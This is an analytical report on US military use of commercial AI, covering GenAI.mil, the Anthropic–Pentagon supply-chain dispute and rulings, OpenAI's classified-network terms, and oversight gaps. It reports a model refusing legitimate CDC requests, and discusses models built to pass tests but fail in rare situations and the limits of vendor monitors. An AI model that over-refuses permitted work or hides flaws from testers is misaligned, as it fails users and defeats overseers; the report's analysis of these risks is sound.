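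If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the Pentagon's original classification decisions. That phrase could mean a catalogue of decisions that people have made, or a system that makes them. A system that makes them would be a much bigger change, because the Pentagon has always reserved these decisions for designated officials.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agrees that over-classification is a problem and thinks automation could help, but he warns that AI could misclassify information faster than people do. An adversary might combine several harmless-looking releases to work out something secret, or get it from an ally with weaker security. At an error rate of one in a thousand, 140,000 of the 140 million pages would get the wrong label. Human reviewers might do worse, so a useful trial would give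 the same documents to ACME and to experienced officials and compare their mistakes. Wallin also questioned how short the pilot seemed. The Pentagon didn't immediately tell DefenseScoop which models it would use.

### What is known about errors

There appears to be no public record of a harmful error or data spill on GenAI.mil, and no published survey of its users. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that the site is safe, because many errors would look like ordinary human mistakes.

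The inspector general hasn't published an evaluation of GenAI.mil either. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened a follow-up on earlier AI recommendations in June, but doesn't connect it to GenAI.mil. Some of the office's work on AI is secret. For example, the DoD Office of Inspector General lists as classified a February report on how one intelligence agency had integrated Maven.

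The available feedback comes from individual users. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* found mixed reactions and many questions shortly after the launch, and one official thought the early version was less capable than NIPRGPT. In DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, a regular user considered the site secure and much improved by May 2026, but complained of "clunky workarounds". These complaints are about convenience, not accuracy. A survey could measure how often users find mistakes and how often they give up and do the work by hand. In an April survey by the software company WalkMe, which Rogelberg cites, more than half of workers said they had bypassed AI tools and done the work by hand, and only 9% trusted AI with complex tasks.

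### The case for an approved chatbot

The best argument for GenAI.mil is that many staff would use a chatbot anyway. Michael pointed out that they were already using AI in their private lives. Earlier CDAO guidance had prohibited them from entering sensitive data into public tools, according to DefenseScoop, but a ban is hard to enforce when staff under deadline can use their own phones. SecureWorld (2026) describes GenAI.mil as a way to use commercial AI without sending sensitive data through consumer products. Data that staff enter into ChatGPT Mil stays in its own environment and doesn't train OpenAI's models, according to Fortune (2026).

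This probably improves security, though nobody has published figures on how much unapproved use there was before or how much remains. Part of the benefit predates GenAI.mil, because NIPRGPT already gave staff an approved alternative. GenAI.mil's added benefit depends on how many people use it who would otherwise have used a public chatbot.

Supporters can also argue that people learn a tool's limits by using it on small tasks. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a regulation will be more careful when it summarises an intelligence report. Having three vendors' models on one site should help, since a user can ask two of them the same question and investigate when the answers differ.

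But people learn only from the mistakes they notice. A travel form with the wrong date gets sent back the next day, while an omission in a long report may never be noticed. Glassman said he had used the site daily for five months and couldn't recall ever regretting it. He may have chosen suitable tasks, but an official who had stopped noticing errors would probably give the same answer.

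## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil as well, but its talks with Anthropic broke down over what the military could use the model for. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national-security systems. It issued separate designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different federal court. In August one court struck down the designation before it, and in September the other court upheld the remaining one.

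### Claude's early place in defence work

The most detailed public account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote it, ruled for Anthropic on most points, but her history of the relationship relies largely on facts the government didn't dispute.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. In July 2025 CDAO awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

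Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In its September decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit said lethal autonomous warfare could involve Claude identifying a target, determining that the criteria for attacking it were met, and launching the strike. The Pentagon's records show no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

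### The negotiation

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic it must drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" before Claude could join GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Under Secretary Emil Michael, and they were still exchanging draft contract language in early March.

Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. He took this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin treated it as an offer to make the bans more flexible. Both descriptions are fair. Allowing exceptions by phone is less strict than a flat ban, but no commander would want to plan an operation without knowing whether the company would grant one.

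Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it didn't accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on February 27. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

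Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's argument is mainly about democratic authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon. Voters can replace a president but not the head of a software company. A military that buys from five AI vendors might have to follow five sets of private rules, and officers would have to remember which model they could use for each task. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, reported that a Pentagon spokesman said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. By that account, the Pentagon was defending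 its right to decide on these uses and had no plan to pursue them.

Thayer (2026) adds a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to the "operational uncertainty" when a vendor of critical software keeps control over lawful military uses. Troops who have planned around a model need to know that it will work when the mission begins, and a supplier that disapproves of the mission could leave them without it.

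Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that Anthropic knew its models' failure modes better than a customer could. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold phone-location records, travel bookings and social-media posts on millions of people. Analysts could never connect all those records by hand, but a model might build a profile of every person without anyone breaking a law. Anthropic also feared that Claude would collect more about Americans than its user intended.

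The reliability argument gives a strong reason to wait but a weaker one for letting the vendor decide. Testers can measure whether a model can tell a tank from a school bus, and the Pentagon's own ethical principles require the Pentagon to test for this. Anthropic relied on its own training and testing, and Lin's ruling contains no error rates that an outsider could examine. The surveillance argument is different because a more accurate model would make the problem worse, and only new law could address it.

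### Two designations and an order to remove Claude

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded that no statute authorised that part of the order.

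The formal designations, dated March 3, relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress first passed in 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. The 2018 act is easier to apply to a domestic supplier, which is clearly a "person" but may not count as an "adversary."

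Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo on March 2. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. He also cited the company's contract terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the fact that one of its executives had once questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days.

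### The California case

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9. In California it challenged the section 3252 designation along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and on March 26 Lin blocked all of them while the case continued. The administration then removed the labels and let government staff and contractors keep using Claude, according to a court filing described in China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026). The injunction didn't require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and the Pentagon could still lawfully switch vendors.

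The government also told the court that its orders were much narrower than Hegseth's post had suggested. Contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She relied largely on the officials' own words. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance". Michael's memo attributed the rise in risk partly to Anthropic's dealings with the press. The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin didn't believe this, because nobody at the Pentagon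 had raised a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252, which she read as covering secret sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. The procedure was faulty too. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it himself. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work, but his letters didn't discuss any. The government also gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting.

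Lin ruled partly against Anthropic, rejecting its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and finding in favor of several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

### The Washington case

Lin's ruling in California didn't affect the designation under the 2018 act, which only the D.C. Circuit can review. On September 3 Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under that act was still in force, so his statement didn't contradict Lin's ruling.

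The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend Anthropic's supply-chain risk label, but acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply-chain risk. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against having courts manage the military's AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

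On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk. They gave three reasons: Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. That left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

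The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. The 2018 act normally requires advance notice but allows a delay when national security is urgently at stake. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received a letter on March 4 but didn't see the determination behind the designation until March 19, ten days after it sued.

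The two rulings are compatible on statutory grounds because they involve different statutes, but they are much harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Looking at the same few weeks, Lin saw punishment for speech, while the D.C. majority saw a failed contract negotiation. The breadth of the measures may explain part of the difference. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, whereas the D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

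Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the act's definition of a supply-chain risk, but that was the majority's position, so the summary is presumably missing the word "not".

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The court doesn't seem to have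 announced a decision by early December.

### What a vendor can see and change

Both cases depend partly on how much technical control a company has over its model once the model is running on a government network.

Suppose the intelligence office's summariser ran on Claude Gov. Anthropic would supply the model, and the Pentagon or a contractor would install it. According to the evidence Lin accepted, Anthropic couldn't then see the reports analysts entered, change the model or switch it off. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the tool can't block anything. The model doesn't change by itself, so to improve it Anthropic would have to train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies would test before the Pentagon decided whether to install it.

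This evidence came from two Anthropic executives, so it isn't independent. But the government had strong reason to challenge it and offered nothing in reply, changing its argument instead. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers said that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The most alarming claim in the original memo, that Anthropic could interfere during a battle, therefore had no support by the time Lin ruled.

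The evidence about remote control doesn't apply to every version of Claude. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. In 2025, a commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, apparently because they resembled dangerous requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. The government cited the episode repeatedly in court, but Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution.

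The argument about updates is harder to dismiss, because a vendor could in principle train a new model to behave normally in tests and fail only in some rare situation, such as an operation in a particular country. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model and controls when to install it, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss such a flaw. That was enough to decide the case, but it doesn't show that the tests would find such a flaw, since nobody can try every possible prompt.

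But models from Google, OpenAI and xAI carry the same risk. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the Pentagon takes hidden flaws seriously, it should test every vendor's models more thoroughly, though Hegseth's 30-day rule leaves less time for that.

The D.C. Circuit emphasised what a vendor does before delivery. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, and has blocked certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. These choices are built into the model, so they remain after the vendor loses access. A contract promising "all lawful uses" wouldn't remove them. A model could still refuse a lawful order, and a commander would see a refusal at the wrong moment as a failure, whatever the reason.

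The two courts' technical findings are therefore compatible. Anthropic seems to have no control over a copy of Claude Gov after installation, but a lot of influence over how it was built. The courts disagree about whether that influence, together with a contract dispute, makes a supplier a security risk. A refusal that testers can reproduce looks more like a performance problem than sabotage, and the Pentagon could deal with it by writing its requirements into the contract and rejecting models that don't meet them. Lin's ruling mentions no case of Claude Gov refusing a task during a military operation.

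### What the removal cost

The 180-day deadline fell at the beginning of September. The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products and removed them from Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published what this cost, how many systems it affected, or whether the replacements work as well.

Developers who replace a model have to rewrite prompts, reconnect software and repeat tests, because the new model will make different mistakes on the same reports. Trade associations told the California court that their members were having to re-engineer products to keep their defence contracts. Several civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days of Trump's order, before anyone had written a formal risk assessment. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although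 that agency has nothing to do with weapons.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. Lin's injunction prevented much of this, so the estimate remains a forecast, and it comes from an interested party. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about the designation.

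The six-month phase-out also weakens the claim of urgency. The Pentagon called Claude an unacceptable threat but continued to use it, including during the war with Iran. Officials could reasonably answer that removing a working system in wartime would have been more dangerous than keeping it for a few months. But if the Pentagon could keep using Claude for months, it is hard to see why the risk was too urgent to give the company a few days' notice.

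Meanwhile, other parts of the government were building closer ties with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work, and news reports indicated that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software. An agency might trust a model to find bugs but not to help run a battle, though the government submitted no evidence that it had drawn this distinction.

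### Contracts as a safety mechanism

Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to keep its promise to follow the two bans. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. If an analyst had used Claude to track American protesters, the company would probably have learned of it only from a whistleblower, a journalist or a partner.

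In the one known attempt to find out how the military had used a model, an Anthropic executive asked a defence software company about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. A vendor that can't see how customers use its model has to ask, and other vendors will probably ask less if asking can be treated as evidence of hostility.

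A contract also can't protect people once the customer no longer wants the product. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, so a usage limit can keep one company's model out of a project without stopping the project. A limit works better if several leading vendors insist on it, or if the model is so much better than its rivals that the government will accept conditions to get it. Hegseth said on February 24 that he had many other vendors to choose from.

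The D.C. ruling makes it riskier for contractors to insist on a limit. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may also become more careful about making disputes with the Pentagon public. Public disputes are one of the few ways outsiders learn what terms the military is asking for.

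The bans may still have achieved something. They applied for about two years with no publicly known violations, though with so little visibility, that is only weak evidence that the Pentagon complied. The dispute also prompted a public argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons that a quiet contract wouldn't have started.

The two courts were asked whether the government had used its powers lawfully. Neither decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, or whether the law adequately protects Americans from surveillance by AI. Testing a model for a particular military job is a task for engineers. The Pentagon and Anthropic spent three months exchanging contract language on autonomous weapons, but nothing in Lin's account suggests that they tried to agree on a test for when Claude would be ready.

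## The agreements to run commercial models on classified networks

In February 2026 Claude was the only frontier model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to put their AI on classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX (which owns the developer of Grok) and Reflection (a start-up backed by NVIDIA). Anthropic wasn't among them because it had refused to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude.

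### What the Pentagon announced

The Department of War's announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, covers impact levels 6 and 7, the grades for classified networks, and describes the purpose as "lawful operational use". It doesn't name any models or give contract terms, prices or start dates. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), a Pentagon spokesperson said that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, it was unclear how many of the eight had full authorization to deploy, so some may not have had working systems in May.

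Under Secretary Emil Michael told CNBC that the suppliers included companies with proprietary models, infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and providers of open-source models, which were new to the Pentagon. The Pentagon can keep its own copy of an open model, so the developer can't withdraw it and testers can examine how it works. But the Pentagon then has to do all the monitoring itself.

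ChatGPT and Grok are the only newly added models that officials have clearly described in classified use. Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, including everything in the Maven Smart System (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users had tried Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a fuller list by early December. Google's agreement allows classified use of Gemini, but it is unclear whether that use has begun. Claude was no longer used in Maven by October, although the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos in the spring.

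Google's contract states that its AI isn't meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*. Google reportedly has no veto over lawful operations and must adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent the deal, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, but OpenAI says it kept control of its own filters.

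### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27 and described it the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It seems to be the only one of the eight companies to have published contract language. The document lists three "red lines": OpenAI's technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems.

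OpenAI relies on more than the contract to enforce these limits. It provides the model only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the filters and other safeguards around the model) and says it can check that nobody crosses the red lines. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the model, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

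OpenAI's contract is looser than the red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic had refused, and most of its restrictions refer to existing laws and Pentagon policies. Lawfare points out that this leaves the Pentagon to interpret them. The reliance on existing rules may explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits after rejecting Anthropic's, since those rules already applied to it.

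OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes can't loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing, but the sentence on human control of weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues from Supreme Court precedent that "lawful purposes" means whatever is lawful when the government uses the system. The unpublished parts of the contract might settle the question, which has become more pressing since Trump ordered a revision of the directive.

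### Weapons and automated decisions

The contract prohibits using the model to "independently direct" autonomous weapons wherever law or policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike, the clause prohibits less than OpenAI's red line appears to.

OpenAI argues that its cloud-only arrangement rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the weapon. A drone that has lost its radio link would need one. But a model in a data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates to a connected drone or a missile battery. The arrangement makes some autonomous weapons impractical, and the contract has to cover the others.

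A breach would be hard for OpenAI to detect. If an officer asked ChatGPT to rank twenty buildings as possible targets, OpenAI's filters could flag the request, but they couldn't show whether the officer then spent an hour checking the list or approved it in ten seconds. People in the room would know, and an OpenAI engineer working alongside them might too. Investigators could later compare the model's rankings with the strikes, if someone had kept records of both.

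The limit on automated decisions has the same weakness. It covers only decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under existing rules. If no rule requires human approval, the Pentagon can automate a decision without breaching the clause, however much it matters to the person affected.

### Surveillance of Americans

The February text of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After widespread criticism, OpenAI announced stronger language on March 2. Under the new language, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and the Pentagon accepts that this rules out deliberate tracking, including with personal data bought from companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the wording but had not formally signed it.

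Purchased data was one of the main concerns in the Anthropic dispute, so this was an improvement. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects to the words "intentionally" and "deliberately". For years the government has said that it collects Americans' messages only incidentally, while watching foreigners, and it could make the same argument here.

Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, gives the example of US Special Operations Command buying location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% were Americans, the military had acquired the movements of almost a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them. Laperruque works on surveillance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, but wrote in a personal capacity.

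He also points out that the government uses "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already has. For example, an analyst might ask a model to search purchased records for everyone who had visited a certain website and then travelled to a protest. OpenAI could reply that the new language expressly covers the "use" of such data. That seems the better reading, but it depends on whether the search counts as "tracking" or "monitoring", which the published text doesn't define.

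OpenAI has responded to critics by saying that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Before the company published the amendment, its researcher Boaz Barak said both sides understood the contract to prohibit bulk collection and analysis, but he couldn't point to a clause that did so, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. Such an understanding becomes less useful if the people who reached it leave their jobs and a later government lawyer reads the contract differently in a secret memo. Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for buying this kind of data, and that no independent court has ruled on the practice.

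OpenAI is more likely to notice surveillance than misuse of a weapon, because the evidence is often in the prompt. A filter could flag a request to build profiles of people at a list of Ohio addresses. It would have more trouble with location records that identify phones only by a string of digits. The people in the data would probably never find out, so they couldn't complain.

OpenAI also says the Pentagon promised not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, use the service without a new agreement. The clauses it quotes don't include this promise, so it may be in another part of the contract or a separate assurance. The promise should be fairly easy to enforce, because administrators can see which organisation each account belongs to. If the office with the AI summariser were part of the Defense Intelligence Agency, it couldn't use ChatGPT under this agreement, but an intelligence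 team at an Army headquarters probably could. Laperruque asks what would happen in a joint task force, or if an excluded agency asked another office to run a search for it.

### What OpenAI could do about a breach

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier usually has to keep working while it disputes a breach by the government. The Pentagon can use more flexible agreements for prototypes, so OpenAI may have negotiated broader rights, but it hasn't published any such terms.

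Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that repeating a legal duty in a contract doesn't change the duty but can change the remedies. OpenAI generally couldn't sue the government for violating other people's constitutional rights, but it could sue if the government broke a promise made to OpenAI in its contract.

OpenAI might not do so, given what happened to Anthropic. It would also have to act on evidence that was probably classified, most of which it couldn't explain to the public or its own staff.

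NSPM-11 may have weakened OpenAI's position further. The memorandum bars vendors from blocking or changing critical systems on their own, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "full discretion" over its filters. The two sides may have changed the arrangement since March or agreed that the filters don't count as part of the system. OpenAI's published account, last updated before the memorandum, doesn't address this.

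The cleared engineers could be the most effective safeguard because they can see things that a contract manager in San Francisco can't, but their main job is to help the customer. A February 27 contract document that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit provides for OpenAI engineers to work in combat commands and other "warfighting support settings" (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). The government blacked out the document's entire "System Oversight" section. OpenAI hasn't said how many engineers there are, which logs they can read, or whether they can stop a use they object to.

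Another document from the lawsuit described models for national-security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon says the phrase isn't in any active contract with OpenAI.

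The Pentagon has a reasonable case for fewer refusals, because an analyst who studies bomb-makers needs a model that will discuss bombs. But refusals are one of the few safeguards that work without human monitoring. The best approach would be to test both how often the model refuses legitimate requests and how often it helps with prohibited ones. The February 27 contract has a section on testing and refining these models, but the government blacked out its text.

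### What isolation does to assurance

Classified networks are separate from the public internet and open only to people with clearances. This protects secrets but also keeps out many of the people who would normally find faults in a commercial model. Public evidence confirms some of the effects, and others follow from how classified work is organised.

The best-documented effect is on the vendor's monitoring. On a public service, the company can scan conversations for misuse and investigate suspicious accounts. Anthropic can't do this once the Pentagon has deployed its models, according to a court filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI says its filters will run on its classified service. Both accounts can be true, because a company can install monitoring software inside the isolated network. But the alerts would quote classified prompts, so presumably only cleared staff could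 read them. OpenAI's much larger team outside that group could then do little to help.

Reports of mistakes probably stay secret too, though this is an inference. If the summariser wrongly reported that a missile unit had moved, a useful description of the mistake would reveal that the United States was watching the unit, so the office might tell only its own security staff. Even cleared staff see only the secrets they need for their work, so an Air Force team could spend weeks on a fault the Navy had already found.

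Independent researchers can't log in to classified networks, so they can't test the models there. This is an inference from the access rules, but it is hard to see how outsiders could get around them. Researchers can test the public versions of ChatGPT and Grok, and many of the results should carry over if the underlying models are the same. But the classified versions may have different filters, instructions or training. For example, a researcher who found that the public ChatGPT invented 2% of its citations wouldn't know whether the rate on a classified network was 1% or 5%.

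There is fairly good evidence that new versions have to reach the network by a separate route, with their own security checks. The California ruling described such a process for Claude, and *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (Defense One, 2026) cites sources who said it could take three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool onto classified networks. It seems likely that a fix released to the public could take weeks to reach the classified copy. One advantage of the delay is that test results stay valid for longer, because the model won't change overnight.

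Testing the summariser properly means using real intelligence reports, so the test set would be classified. The people who write the questions and mark the answers would need clearances, and the tests would have to run on approved computers. A vendor engineer without a clearance could learn that the model had failed 30 questions, but not what they were. Testers could use invented reports instead, but these might lack the jargon, gaps and contradictions that make real ones difficult. Some testing tools may also be missing, as the Marine Corps told GAO.

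The 2025 contracts allow Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to receive "benchmarks datasets" for defence uses, according to The Intercept. These would help the companies find weaknesses in their models, but a company that has the test questions can train its model to answer them. The Pentagon should keep a separate test set that no vendor has seen. If that set is secret, its questions are also unlikely to end up on a public website and then in a model's training data.

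Under the same contracts, the companies brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and forecast the risks of future ones. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report their own products' risks creates a conflict of interest. The companies know more about their models than anyone else, so the Pentagon should ask them, but it also needs enough testers of its own to check the answers.

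### Who can still look inside

Inspectors general at the Pentagon, the NSA and several other intelligence agencies can examine classified records and question staff. They also take complaints from employees and contractors, so an OpenAI engineer who saw a model profiling Americans could lawfully report it to them. They have started to look at AI. The Pentagon's inspector general, for example, has produced a secret report on Maven.

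Inspectors general often take a year or more to complete an audit, and a vendor might release several new models in that time. The Secretary of Defense can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain intelligence and operational matters for national-security reasons, although Congress must be told. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and many others in January 2025, which may make their successors more cautious.

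The armed services and intelligence committees in Congress can hold secret hearings, demand documents and change the law, and the appropriations committees can withhold money. By law, the president must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. But members have to know enough to ask the right questions, and few of their cleared staff are AI specialists. A senator who learns that a model is unreliable usually can't say so in public, which makes it harder to win support for a new law.

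Government lawyers review many of the activities in which staff use AI. Military lawyers advise commanders on strikes, and intelligence lawyers apply rules approved by the attorney general for handling Americans' data. A special court reviews surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but it doesn't review ordinary purchases of commercial data. A lawyer can tell an analyst whether a search is legal, but legal review is unlikely to catch the error if the model then confuses two people with the same name.

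The intelligence agencies have their own AI rules. In 2020 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published six ethical principles, with a framework of questions for staff to ask about a system's purpose, data, testing and human oversight. The framework is a guide, so its value depends on how well staff follow it. The agencies' older standards for written analysis may be more useful for the summariser, because an editor can check a page against them without knowing anything about AI. Those standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty and separate facts from their own judgments, even if a model wrote the first draft.

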